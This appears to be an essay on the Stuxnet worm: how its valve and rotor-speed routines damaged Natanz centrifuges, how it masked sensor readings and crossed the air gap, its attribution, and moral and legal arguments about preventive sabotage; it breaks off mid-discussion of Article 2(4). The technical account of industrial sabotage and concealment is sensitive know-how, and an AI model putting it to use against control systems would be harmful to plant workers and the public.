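# Stuxnet as preventive sabotage and the legal threshold for the use of force

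## What was done to the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. Its makers designed it to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz, an enrichment plant in central Iran, where it operated in the late 2000s. A small security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Researchers and journalists widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither government has formally admitted responsibility. It was meant to slow a programme that might one day yield a nuclear weapon, not to respond to an attack under way, so lawyers have argued ever since about whether it broke the rules on force between states. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have cited it as the nearest precedent for covertly disrupting a rival state's AI project. Both arguments depend on physical details that are easy to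 get wrong and on an attribution that is well supported but not certain.

### The plant and its weak point

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for ordinary reactor fuel and to about ninety per cent for a bomb. A gas centrifuge does this by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall of the rotor. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes enriched gas forward and depleted gas back. A cascade at Natanz held 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and fresh gas entered at the tenth.

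Iran used the IR-1, a poor centrifuge based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole and later sold. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner reconstructed the plant's workings from the attack code and press photographs of the control room. He concluded that Iran never managed to run the IR-1 reliably but could build it faster than it broke. Iranian engineers coped with the constant breakage by fitting every centrifuge with three fast shut-off valves. When a machine began to vibrate, the valves isolated it, and technicians replaced it while the rest of the cascade kept running. Isolating several machines in one stage raised the gas pressure there, and these centrifuges tolerate very little pressure, so the engineers added an exhaust valve to each stage to release the excess. Langner judged that Iran could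 not have sustained enrichment without this protection system.

Industrial controllers made by the German company Siemens ran the valves and motors. An industrial controller is a small computer with no screen or keyboard of its own. Engineers write its instructions on an ordinary Windows computer and then load them onto the controller. The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, a separation called an air gap, so an attacker needed somebody to carry the software in, knowingly or not. The later versions of Stuxnet also relied on zero-day flaws, which Mueller and Yadegari, in *The Stuxnet Worm*, define as weaknesses that attackers exploit before the program's developers know of them. Stuxnet used four, all in Microsoft Windows, an unprecedented number at the time.

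### The first routine: closing the valves

The earliest known version of Stuxnet attacked the protection system. Analysts at the American security company Symantec numbered it 0.5, and *Stuxnet 0.5: The Missing Link*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, traces its behaviour step by step.

To confirm its location, Stuxnet first compared the labels that the plant's engineers had given to their valves and sensors with an expected layout: modules numbered A21 to A28, up to 18 cascades in a module, 15 stages in a cascade, and a set number of centrifuges in each stage. Where the layout matched, it picked six cascades and waited for steady operation, which required at least one cascade to have run for more than 35 days, or all six to have run for a combined total of more than 297 days. It then recorded 21 snapshots of the sensor readings, one second apart.

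The routine then shut the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each chosen cascade. It closed off every machine in the two stages at either end, where enriched and depleted gas leave the cascade, and between half and five-sixths of the machines in most of the stages in between. It left the feed stage fully open, so gas kept flowing in with no way out, and the pressure rose. The exhaust valves also had to stay shut for this to work. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the attackers did this by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that the devices controlling the exhaust valves registered any pressure as normal.

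The routine stopped raising the pressure when the reading near the feed stage passed five times its expected value, or when a time limit of about two hours ran out. It then opened nearly all the auxiliary valves, which control flow into and out of whole stages. It blocked any intervention for several minutes and reset itself to wait for another opportunity.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether this attack worked, and the attackers' aim is also unclear. McDonald and colleagues stress that at five times normal pressure the gas could solidify and seriously damage the whole system. Langner agrees that this could happen but doubts that the attackers intended it, because it would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller and Iranian engineers examining the wreckage would have found the cause fairly easily. He takes the close monitoring of pressure and vibration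 as a sign that the attackers meant to strain the rotors and make them fail early, perhaps weeks after an attack. The stopping rules fit his reading better, since a routine meant to wreck a cascade outright would have little need to stop, clean up and start again.

### The second routine: changing the speeds

By mid-2009 the attackers had switched to a simpler method. The newer versions of Stuxnet still carried the valve code, disabled and incomplete, but attacked the centrifuges' motors instead. Each centrifuge has its own motor, and a device called a frequency converter sets the motor's speed by setting the frequency of the current. At the IR-1's nominal frequency of 1,064 hertz, the rotor turns 1,064 times a second.

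Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) worked out the timetable in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Symantec's main analysis of the worm. The code first monitored the frequency converters for about 13 days and went further only if they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it set the frequency to 2 hertz, practically a standstill for the motors, and after 50 minutes set it to 1,064 hertz. The high-speed phase repeated after about another 27 days, and the two phases continued to alternate.

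Speeding up or slowing down a centrifuge can break its rotor. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, calculated that the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 443 metres per second at 1,410 hertz, compared with 334 in normal operation, and that 443 is about the most its aluminium can withstand. Slowing down is risky because a rotor passes through certain critical speeds on the way to its working speed and back, and at each one it shakes and may crack. Gas left inside a slowing rotor can also unbalance it.

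The centrifuges probably never reached the speeds that Stuxnet commanded. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research body that tracks nuclear programmes, examined this in a second report, *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). It found that 15 minutes was too short to reach the higher speed at the acceleration rate written into the code, 0.3525 hertz per second. A rotor starting from 1,064 hertz would reach 1,381, and one starting from 1,007, where Iran often ran its machines to reduce the strain on them, would reach only 1,324. A rotor might still be destroyed by passing through a resonance on the way to those speeds, but they are too low to make the metal fail. In the slow phase, the frequency might have dropped by less than 200 hertz before the time ran out.

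Other features support the same conclusion. The routine switched off the converters' warnings, but Symantec found nothing in it that would have stopped the plant from removing the gas from a malfunctioning centrifuge. Langner adds that the attackers did not interfere with the protection system this time, although a small piece of their older code would have disabled it. He calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon", meant to shorten the life of the centrifuges and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

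Analysts did not know at first that Natanz was the target. When Symantec announced the first edition of its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), it admitted that it could not tell from the code whether the worm was driving a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt, and it asked outside experts for help. The first good clue was the frequency to which the code returned the motors, 1,064 hertz. In mid-2008, two years before the worm was discovered, a government official had told Albright's institute that this was the IR-1's nominal frequency. The disabled valve code was written for six groups of 164 devices, each arranged in 15 clusters like a Natanz cascade. The labels in version 0.5, which was found later, matched module names at the plant. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used converters from either of the two manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish, that the speed attack checked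 for. Even so, the match is close enough to leave little doubt about the intended target. The effect is harder to establish, because nobody has published how many controllers at Natanz Stuxnet infected, and as Langner concedes, the breakdowns that inspectors recorded in 2009 could in theory have had another cause. How many machines and how much time Iran lost is also disputed.

### What the operators saw

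During the valve attack, Stuxnet replayed the 21 seconds of stored readings in a loop until the attack ended, so the control room's screens and the automatic alarms both received normal readings. The plant's own control program kept running, but on false inputs, and its commands no longer reached the valves. Popular accounts say Stuxnet played recorded readings back to the control room while the centrifuges tore themselves apart. That is true of the valve attack, but Langner, who helped spread this account, later called it the most common technical misconception about the worm.

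The speed attack used a cruder method of concealment, suspending the controller's legitimate program for up to an hour. The monitoring screens took their figures from the controller's memory, which was not updated during the suspension, so any display of rotor speed would have stayed frozen at the last normal value. This was enough to avoid suspicion because rotor speed is supposed to be constant. The method was also riskier, because an engineer using standard diagnostic tools would sooner or later have noticed the stalled program, and Langner points out that anyone in the hall without ear protection could hear 164 centrifuges slowing down together.

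Both versions of Stuxnet also hid the instructions they added to the controllers. They intercepted traffic between the controllers and the Windows computers used to program them, so an engineer who inspected a controller from an infected computer saw only its original instructions.

The confusion was deliberate, according to officials who spoke to the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) quotes a participant who hoped the Iranians would blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence". The officials said that plant managers shut down whole groups of 164 machines after a few had failed, and that they dismissed staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, also heard that Iran had stopped trusting its instruments and had posted people in the plant to report by radio what they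 saw.

### From 2005 to the discovery

The earliest firm date for Stuxnet is 3 November 2005, when somebody registered the domain names of the servers that version 0.5 would contact. Each server displayed a home page for a fictitious advertising agency. McDonald and colleagues list four recovered versions of the worm and say that others existed.

| Version | Dated by | How it spread | What it attacked | Built-in stop date |
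|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Sample sent to a public virus-scanning service, 15 November 2007 | Siemens project files only | Valves | 4 July 2009 |
| 1.001 | Build date, 22 June 2009 | Also USB sticks and local networks | Rotor speeds | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.100 | Build date, 1 March 2010 | Also a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files | Rotor speeds | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.101 | Build date, 14 April 2010 | Almost the same as 1.100 | Rotor speeds | 24 June 2012 |

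These dates are hard to reconcile with what officials have told reporters. Sanger traces the operation to 2006, after the servers already existed, but groundwork could have come before presidential approval. A second mismatch is harder to explain. Sanger's sources describe centrifuges "spinning out of control in 2008", and tests of speed changes before President George W. Bush left office in January 2009, whereas the only known version from those years closed valves. An early version that changed the centrifuges' speed may be among those never recovered, or the officials may have remembered several phases as one.

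Stuxnet 0.5 spread only when someone opened or shared an infected Siemens project file, so its makers needed a person close to the plant. From June 2009 the worm could copy itself across local networks and from USB sticks, which suggests to Langner that the attackers had lost their direct access. Each copy recorded the machines it had passed through, so Falliere and colleagues could trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. One of the ten occurred only twelve hours after the attackers had built the program. The attackers probably used these organisations to reach the plant, which had no internet connection, because a contractor could bring in an infected laptop.

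From there the worm spread much further. The Belarusian company VirusBlokAda reported it on 17 June 2010. Symantec began monitoring traffic to the control servers in July, and by 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, and found traces of the worm in more than 155 countries. The count excludes machines that could not reach the internet, including the computers the attackers cared about most. New reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers rather than because the worm had stopped spreading.

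Sanger's sources say the worm escaped by accident. According to them, a programming error let it jump to an engineer's computer while the computer was attached to the centrifuges, and it began to copy itself around the world when he later went online. Officials briefing President Barack Obama suspected that the Israelis had modified the worm, and Vice President Joseph Biden said, "It's got to be the Israelis." Langner says a laptop could not have caught the worm this way, because an infected controller held only the sabotage instructions and none of the code that spreads the worm. He thinks it spread through contractors who connected the same laptops at Natanz and at other clients' sites. Symantec's infection histories support him, since the chains of infection start at outside organisations. He also notes that the worm sent details of each infected machine back to its makers, so they must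 have expected it to reach bystanders.

The attackers built in limits. The worm deleted itself from a USB stick after spreading from it to three computers. The sabotage code did nothing on a computer without the Siemens software, and even on a Siemens controller it stayed idle unless the attached equipment matched its target. After the stop date, the worm would not install itself on any more machines. These precautions mostly worked, but Falliere and colleagues found a leftover fragment of code that could, by coincidence, have altered three values on an unrelated controller. The attackers also could not recall the worm. It had no way to remove its malicious instructions from a controller, and after Iran cut off the control servers in August 2010, it ran entirely on its own.

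### Who made it

The code alone shows that its developers were well resourced and extremely well informed. Symantec estimated that a core team of five to ten people worked on it for six months, not counting managers, testers and whoever built a replica of the target for practice. Langner wrote that whoever supplied the plant data "may as well know the favorite pizza toppings" of the local head of engineering. This narrows the field to states with good intelligence on Iran but does not identify which were responsible. Early commentators emphasized two pieces of text in the program: the word "myrtus", which some linked to the biblical Esther, and a number that could be the date on which Iran executed a prominent Jewish businessman in 1979. These clues are close to worthless as evidence. Falliere and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions from either, since an attacker would naturally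 want to implicate somebody else.

Links to other hacking tools are stronger evidence of who made Stuxnet. In 2015 the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab described a highly skilled hacking group it named the Equation Group, which outside researchers generally take to be part of the US National Security Agency (NSA) or close to it. The group had used two of Stuxnet's zero-day flaws in another worm before Stuxnet did, and Kaspersky concluded that the two teams were either the same or working closely together. A leak of the group's tools in 2017 allowed a firmer test, and in 2020 the researcher Facundo Muñoz reported that the leaked tools and Stuxnet's own had drawn on the same private set of programming libraries. That is good evidence that the tools had a common source, but it does not settle who ran the operation, because allied services can lend each other tools. There are signs that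 several did, since McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 and its successors had code bases different enough to suggest separate developers.

Sanger's reporting is the most detailed evidence and carries the most weight. Over 18 months, he interviewed current and former American, European and Israeli officials, who spoke anonymously. They described a covert action code-named Olympic Games. By their account, Bush wanted an option in 2006 between accepting Iranian enrichment and bombing it. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supply chain for years, to little effect. General James Cartwright of US Strategic Command and a group of intelligence officials proposed attacking the plant's control computers. They started with software that mapped those computers and reported back to the NSA. The agency then wrote the worm with Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence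 unit. The Americans wanted Israel's skills and its sources inside Natanz, and they hoped a working alternative would dissuade Israel from an air strike.

The officials said the United States tested the worm on centrifuges of the same design that Libya had surrendered in 2003, and spread the work over several national laboratories so that few people could guess its purpose. Near the end of Bush's term, somebody laid the rubble of a destroyed centrifuge on a table in the White House Situation Room. Bush urged his successor to keep the programme going, and Obama did. When the worm escaped in 2010, Obama asked whether to shut it down. He was told that it was still causing damage and that nobody knew how much Iran had understood, and he ordered the attacks to continue.

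The officials seem reliable about who carried out the sabotage but less so about when and how. They were numerous and came from more than one country, and code links that emerged years later point to the same American agency. But their story of the worm's escape fails on technical grounds. They also place the largest loss of centrifuges in the weeks after the worm's discovery in the summer of 2010, while the inspection reports that Albright and colleagues studied show a loss of about that size between November 2009 and late January 2010. The earlier date also fits a statement by Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic agency, who said in November 2010 that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". The code and the testimony are largely independent evidence of the American role. The evidence of Israel's role is mainly the testimony,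 with some support from a *Daily Telegraph* report that Stuxnet was included among the Israeli military chief's successes in a film shown at his retirement party.

The record is weakest on how the worm first got in. Officials who spoke to Sanger said that engineers and maintenance workers, some of them spies and some unwitting, carried USB sticks. Zetter and Modderkolk's *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (2019) reported that in 2004 the CIA and Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, asked for help from the Dutch service, the AIVD, which recruited an Iranian engineer. By this account, he posed as a mechanic for a front company, gathered data on the plant and later helped to bring in the worm. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* attributed the story to four intelligence sources. They did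 not settle which method he used. According to SC Media's *Dutch agency recruited Iranian mole to help U.S. and Israel plant Stuxnet*, he either used a USB stick himself or infected the system of one of the plant's engineers. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* also reported that Germany supplied technical details of the Siemens equipment, according to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019).

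In January 2024, after two years of work and conversations with 43 people by Cyber Daily's account, *de Volkskrant* named the infiltrator as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer based in Dubai, and reported that he had installed an early version of the worm. According to the Dutch trade magazine Computable, this replaced the Iranian in the earlier account with a Dutchman, and the USB stick most probably with a water pump. Van Sabben probably did not know the details of what he was doing. He died in a motorcycle accident near Dubai in January 2009, two weeks after the operation by some accounts and two years after it by others. The longer gap would fit the 2007 version. Langner told SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", and the objection is hard to answer unless a computer or storage device came with the pump. The reporter Huib Modderkolk worked on both the 2019 and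 2024 investigations, so they are not independent. A Dutch role of some kind is plausible, but the name and the pump are single-source claims for now. The worm may well have entered by more than one route, since the 2007 and 2009 versions needed different ones.

No government has officially confirmed responsibility for the attack. Sanger noted in 2012 that the United States had only recently acknowledged developing cyberweapons and had never admitted using them. The US Justice Department investigated Cartwright over the leak to the press, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the case had stalled because a trial might force the government to confirm a joint operation with Israel. This is about as close as the public record comes to an admission. Michael Hayden, who directed the CIA from 2006 to 2009, told Sanger that with this attack "somebody crossed the Rubicon", without saying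 who. He answered "I can't say, sorry" when *de Volkskrant* asked him years later to confirm details of the operation.

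## Preventive sabotage and its moral defence

Whoever ordered the sabotage at Natanz struck a country that was not attacking them. A first strike is preemptive if it responds to an attack believed to be about to happen, for instance by bombing aircraft while their crews fuel them for a raid. It is preventive if it responds to a threat that may form later. A state that preempts can point to preparations it has seen, while a state that acts preventively relies on forecasts of what its rival will be able to do and what the rival will then choose to do, either of which may be wrong. Lawyers draw a similar line when they ask whether an attack is "imminent".

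The American strategist John Arquilla separates preventive war, which means fighting now rather than later and for large aims, from preventive force, a short, sharp act meant to avoid a war or stop a confrontation from getting worse. In *An Ounce of (Virtual) Prevention?* (2017), he counts Stuxnet as preventive force, along with Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

Espionage takes information and leaves the target working, while sabotage deliberately damages or degrades another party's equipment, work or results. In an open attack, such as an air raid, the attacker causes damage without seriously trying to hide who did it. The operation against Natanz began as espionage and became sabotage once the code interfered with the centrifuges. In *Could Deploying Stuxnet be a War Crime?* (Opinio Juris, 2011), the international lawyer Duncan Hollis ruled out defending Stuxnet as simple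 spying, because it disrupted the plant instead of just copying its data. Nor was it an open attack, since its makers disguised the damage as ordinary breakdowns.

### How far off the threat was

The case for calling Stuxnet preventive rests on what the American government believed about Iran at the time. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2007) published the main judgements of the National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, the US intelligence agencies' joint assessment, on 3 December that year. The agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. They thought Iran was at least keeping the option open, but wrote that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons". In 2005, they had been highly confident that Iran was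 determined to build them (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

Iran was enriching uranium at Natanz, officially for reactor fuel. Obtaining weapons-grade material is usually the main obstacle to building a bomb. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude*, U.S. agencies thought Iran was unlikely to have enough of it before 2009, and perhaps not until 2015.

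The operation reportedly began under the more alarming estimate and continued under the calmer one, which the agencies published less than three weeks after the oldest known copy of the worm surfaced. An attack was not imminent under either estimate. Even in 2009, the earliest date the agencies gave, Iran would still have had to enrich enough uranium, resume work on a weapon, build one, and then decide to use it or threaten somebody with it.

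### The motives

The officials who spoke to Sanger said the operation was meant to keep Israel from launching an air strike as well as to slow Iran's nuclear programme. Bush also faced pressure at home from hawks such as Vice President Dick Cheney, who urged him to consider a military strike, according to SecurityWeek's *Author David Sanger Says President Obama Ordered Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. An article carried by Harvard's Belfer Center describes fear in both Washington and Iran, after Bush left office, that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu would attack. It links the sabotage to what Obama's aides called a "light footprint strategy" of avoiding full-scale military action.

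Nobody can show that Stuxnet kept Israel from attacking Iran. Arquilla writes only that it "may have" done so. Israel did not bomb Natanz until June 2025, but it may have had other reasons to wait. Some of the officials who described the worm as an alternative to war had also taken part in the operation.

The motive still matters morally because it determines what the sabotage should be compared with. The sabotage added to the harm in the world if the alternative was to leave Iran alone, but it may have reduced that harm if the alternative was an Israeli air raid. Only the United States can use this defence, because Israel cannot excuse the sabotage by pointing to something worse that it would otherwise have done itself.

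### The argument for limited sabotage

Defenders of Stuxnet usually claim more than that it was better than bombing. They claim that it was permissible, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Preventive war is wrong mainly because it does certain and grave harm to meet an uncertain threat.
2. Sabotage of machines does little harm and kills no one.
3. So sabotage can be permissible where preventive war is not.

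As analysts were working out what Stuxnet did, the philosopher Randall Dipert wrote in *The Ethics of Cyberwarfare* (2010) that if a preventive attack is ever justified, it is likely to be something like a cyberattack, which can avoid the usual death and destruction.

In a talk at Oxford, Lucas (2011), who taught ethics at the US Naval Academy, turned the idea into conditions. The attackers must aim only or mainly at military infrastructure, and they must intend to weaken an adversary's capacity for highly destructive operations. They must not target civilians or end up harming them. They must also have tried every other reasonable option, and further delay must only make things worse. Lucas applied these conditions to four cases. The attacks that swamped Estonian computer systems in 2007, after the government moved a military statue, met none of them. Stuxnet passed because it killed nobody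 and stayed inactive on any computer that was not running the right centrifuges.

His verdict depends on treating Natanz as part of an illegal weapons programme. The 2007 estimate supports a weaker claim, that Iran had stopped its weapons work and was running a plant that might later supply a bomb. Such a plant is not obviously military infrastructure. The condition of last resort is also in doubt. World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons* reprints the agencies' judgement that Iran halted its weapons work in 2003 mainly because of international scrutiny and pressure, which is some evidence that peaceful pressure worked. A defender can answer that pressure was not stopping enrichment, which was what mattered by 2007.

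### Is harm what makes preventive war wrong?

According to Lin, Allhoff and Rowe's *War 2.0* (2012), just war theory, the long tradition of thought about when fighting is morally permissible, has recognised only one just cause for war, which is defence against aggression. A state that has attacked nobody keeps its right to be left alone. Harm and uncertainty are clearly part of what is wrong with preventive war too, but if the main objection is that it violates this right, the same objection applies to preventive sabotage, even though quietly breaking a country's centrifuges is a smaller wrong than bombing them.

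Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* is the best-known modern work in this tradition, relaxed the rule in two ways. First, he slightly widened preemption so that, in Lucas's summary, a state may act before an attack is imminent if the threat is real, the state has worked hard to remove it by other means, and waiting will only make matters worse. Second, in a 2006 preface, he distinguished war from force short of war, such as no-fly zones, pinpoint strikes and CIA operations. He wrote that these may all be acts of war in law, but "it is common sense to recognize that they are very different from war". He called the ethics of such measures *jus ad vim*, the just use of force, as a counterpart to *jus ad bellum*, the rules for going to war.

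Philosophers disagree about how much Walzer conceded. Brunstetter and Braun, in *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013), quote him as wanting rules that are "more permissive" than those for war, though not "overly tolerant or permissive". Dipert takes the preface to mean that force short of war is still force and therefore still prohibited. The two readings are compatible if Walzer meant that limited force always needs a justification, but a weaker one than war needs.

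Brunstetter and Braun tried to work out rules for limited force. They wrote mainly about drones and left cyberattacks aside, but their criteria are fairly easy to apply to Stuxnet. On their account, a state may use limited force in response to injuries too small to justify a war, such as an attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of its citizens. It must try some peaceful measures first and must protect civilians more strictly than in war. They also add the probability of escalation to the traditional criteria. If limited force is likely to lead to war, the state must meet the stricter rules for going to war.

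Still, Brunstetter and Braun write that "there must be an imminent threat" before a state resorts even to limited force. They suggest that if Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons, and limited force had a good chance of stopping it, states should try limited force even at the risk that failure would mean war. But they leave open what follows if the threat is "looming instead of imminent". The Iranian threat in 2007 was looming at most, so even a theory designed to permit limited force does not clearly permit Stuxnet.

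Other philosophers find the theory too lenient or unnecessary. C. A. J. Coady, whom Brunstetter and Braun discuss, argues that people should be reluctant to use political violence on any scale, and he sees no need to loosen the rules when the violence is limited. Brunstetter and Frowe (2016) debated whether limited force needs its own principles. Frowe thinks the ordinary rules for war, properly understood, already cover it, while Brunstetter thinks the moral rules are unclear for force that falls between law enforcement and war. These disagreements matter little for Stuxnet, because the ordinary rules also require a just cause.

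The defence finds more support among philosophers who judge rules by their results. Dipert, for example, argued that a state may preempt if the evidence makes an attack roughly 90 per cent likely and the expected damage is high. Nobody could have claimed that an Iranian attack was 90 per cent likely in 2007, when American agencies did not know whether Iran even wanted a nuclear weapon. But if results are what count, the threshold ought to fall as the harm of acting falls, since breaking a rotor takes less certainty to justify than bombing a city. I think this argument accounts for most of the moral defence's appeal.

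By the same reasoning, however, sabotage that only delays a programme needs better evidence than the limited harm it does would alone suggest, because it removes only part of the threat.

### How little harm Stuxnet did

The premise about harm fits what happened fairly well. Nobody has reported a death, and the sabotage code did almost nothing outside its target. But the attackers could not know the outcome when they acted, so the risks they took also count. People worked among centrifuges full of uranium hexafluoride, a toxic gas. ABA Journal's *Cyberattacks* warned that a crash with hot gas inside the machines could have ended in catastrophe, and Hollis thought that anyone who made nuclear centrifuges destroy themselves had to know that bad things could happen. One of his readers replied that a limited release inside the plant was unlikely to cause severe civilian losses. The speed attack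 fits that milder view, since its makers seem to have wanted to wear the rotors out. The valve attack is harder to defend because it risked wrecking a whole cascade.

Lin and colleagues point out that the worm also did some harm outside Iran, since its spread forced upgrades to antivirus software around the world and gave other attackers ideas they soon used. They conclude that Stuxnet arguably caused collateral damage. Attackers often excuse such damage as foreseen but unintended, but Lin and colleagues doubt that this excuse suits cyberattacks, given how precise computers can be. They also see an advantage in cyberattacks because victims can often restore lost data from backups. Stuxnet lacked this advantage because backups cannot repair a cracked rotor.

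Lucas thinks people exaggerate the danger of others copying Stuxnet. He argues that such a weapon takes years of work by many experts, which puts it beyond a teenager or a terrorist cell. His argument does not rule out copying by other states, which can hire experts.

How much Iran itself lost depends partly on what counts as harm. Dipert would include damage to a nation's vital interests and to how its systems function, as well as deaths and physical destruction. He also holds that damage mainly to a country's offensive capability has little moral weight. By that standard, the loss at Natanz was trivial if the plant was meant to produce material for bombs and considerable if it was meant to produce reactor fuel, and the American agencies admitted that they did not know what Iran intended.

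### Escalation

Even a small act of sabotage can start a war. Stewart Baker, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told the ABA Journal that Iran might be entitled to call Stuxnet an act of war, and that he would not be surprised if Iran attacked control systems in the United States. Arquilla describes a slower danger. In 1801 and 1807 the British navy attacked Copenhagen to keep the Danish fleet from helping Napoleon. A century later German leaders feared that Britain would do the same to their growing fleet, and they built ships faster to get through the dangerous period. Arquilla suggests that preventive cyberattacks can produce the same "Copenhagen complex", and notes that Iran installed many more centrifuges after Stuxnet.

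Defenders reply that bombing would have been worse. Arquilla thinks Iran reacted far more mildly than it would have to an air raid, and covert action can make it easier for the victim not to retaliate. This is a good reply only if the real alternative was bombing rather than more diplomacy. The absence of an immediate war doesn't help the defence much either, because Brunstetter and Braun's condition concerns how likely war was when the attackers made their decision.

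### The same worm in Iranian hands

Suppose Iran fears another state that runs a centrifuge plant. Iranian intelligence reports that this state stopped its weapons work four years ago but may want to keep the option of a bomb, and that it will need at least two years, and perhaps eight, to have enough uranium for one. Iranian engineers write a worm that gets into the plant, wears out the rotors, kills nobody and stops spreading on a set date. Iran's leaders deny all knowledge of it.

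If the two premises of the moral defence hold, this operation is exactly as permissible as Stuxnet. Few of Stuxnet's defenders are likely to agree. Hollis considered a similar reversal, in which another state used Stuxnet inside American nuclear weapons plants, and found it hard to imagine that the United States would not regard this as illegal.

A defender could accept the result and grant every state the same licence. One way to judge that position is to ask, as Dipert does of policies generally, whether states would be better off if all of them followed it. He expects a "Cyber Cold War", with perhaps decades of low-level attacks, in which states would be wise not to attack the vital interests of major powers, especially those that can retaliate with conventional weapons. This arrangement would protect strong states much better than weak ones, and the attacks might not stay low-level. Baker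 observes that "weapons that work get used again", and Arquilla suggests that governments think about long campaigns of cyber prevention instead of single operations.

A more promising reply is that Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors and was defying the UN Security Council's demands that it stop enriching uranium, while the state in the example has done neither. Many people will find that difference decisive, but it concerns Iran's conduct, which the original argument did not mention, and not how little damage the worm did. If the feared state had the same record as Iran, Iran's sabotage would be as defensible as America's. Brunstetter and Braun would also normally leave it to the Council to enforce its own demands, and the Council had imposed sanctions on Iran but had not authorised sabotage. The limited harm is therefore a good reason to prefer Stuxnet to an air raid, but it does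 not give a state permission to carry out either.

### Judging an operation that nobody admits

Just war theory traditionally requires a legitimate authority to declare war publicly. Lucas acknowledged that cyberattacks offer plausible deniability instead. The requirement is useful because it lets a government's citizens, allies and victim examine its reasons. After the agencies published their judgements on Iran in 2007, anyone could compare them with the case for bombing. No government published a case for the worm, and the public learned of it from security researchers and reporters. Hollis expected this anonymity to let the attackers, and any successors, act with relative impunity.

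There were reasons for the secrecy, since a public warning would have ruined the operation and a public boast might have forced Iran to respond. Two elected presidents approved the sabotage, so it was under some political control. But they were judging their own case, with evidence that few others could check, and the method's low risk made a wrong judgement more likely. In an essay excerpted in Nextgov's *Is it possible to wage a just cyberwar?* (2012), Lin, Allhoff and Rowe warned that the prospect of war without casualties or political risk might tempt states to attack before they are justified. Arquilla recalls that Winston Churchill called his order to attack the French fleet in 1940 a "hateful decision", and suggests that a leader with cyber options may feel fewer practical or ethical constraints.

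Lin and colleagues also object that Iran could not strike back because it could not be sure who had attacked it, and that this encouraged it towards more extreme behaviour. They give no example of such behaviour, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the view that secrecy helps to keep the peace. Their remedy, which is more interesting, is for states to agree to put a digital signature in every cyberattack, which they could hide inside the code. The attacker could then stay concealed during the operation but still have to answer for it later.

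## Whether Stuxnet was a use of force

An operation can be morally defensible and still be illegal. Lawyers have to decide whether a state used force before they ask whether it had a good enough reason to do so. Most specialists think Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke machines. They are probably right, but the reasoning is not that simple, because Iran could have lost the same machines in ways that hardly anyone would call force.

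### What Article 2(4) forbids

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Non-members have the same duty under customary international law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. The two widely accepted exceptions are self-defence and force authorised by the Security Council.

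Stuxnet is probably not exempt from Article 2(4) just because it took no territory and toppled no government. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), a restatement of the law by independent experts, cites drafting records which suggest that the article's closing words about the UN's purposes make any force between states presumptively illegal. Intelligence agencies reportedly played a large part in the operation, but an act that would be force if the army did it is also force if spies or hired contractors do it for the state.

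The Charter does not define "force", and its wording can support either a narrow or a broad reading. The preamble and Articles 41 and 46 refer to "armed force", so "force" alone in Article 2(4) could mean something broader. But Article 44 also uses "force" alone, and there it clearly means military force. The drafting history gives more support to the narrow reading. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil proposed adding economic measures to the prohibition, and the other states refused. States again declined to treat economic and political pressure as force when they negotiated the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations, a General Assembly resolution that lawyers often use to interpret the Charter. The legal scholar Tobias Kliem, in *You can’t cyber in here, this is the War Room!*, notes that writers from developing countries tend to reject the narrow reading, while those from developed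 countries tend to accept it.

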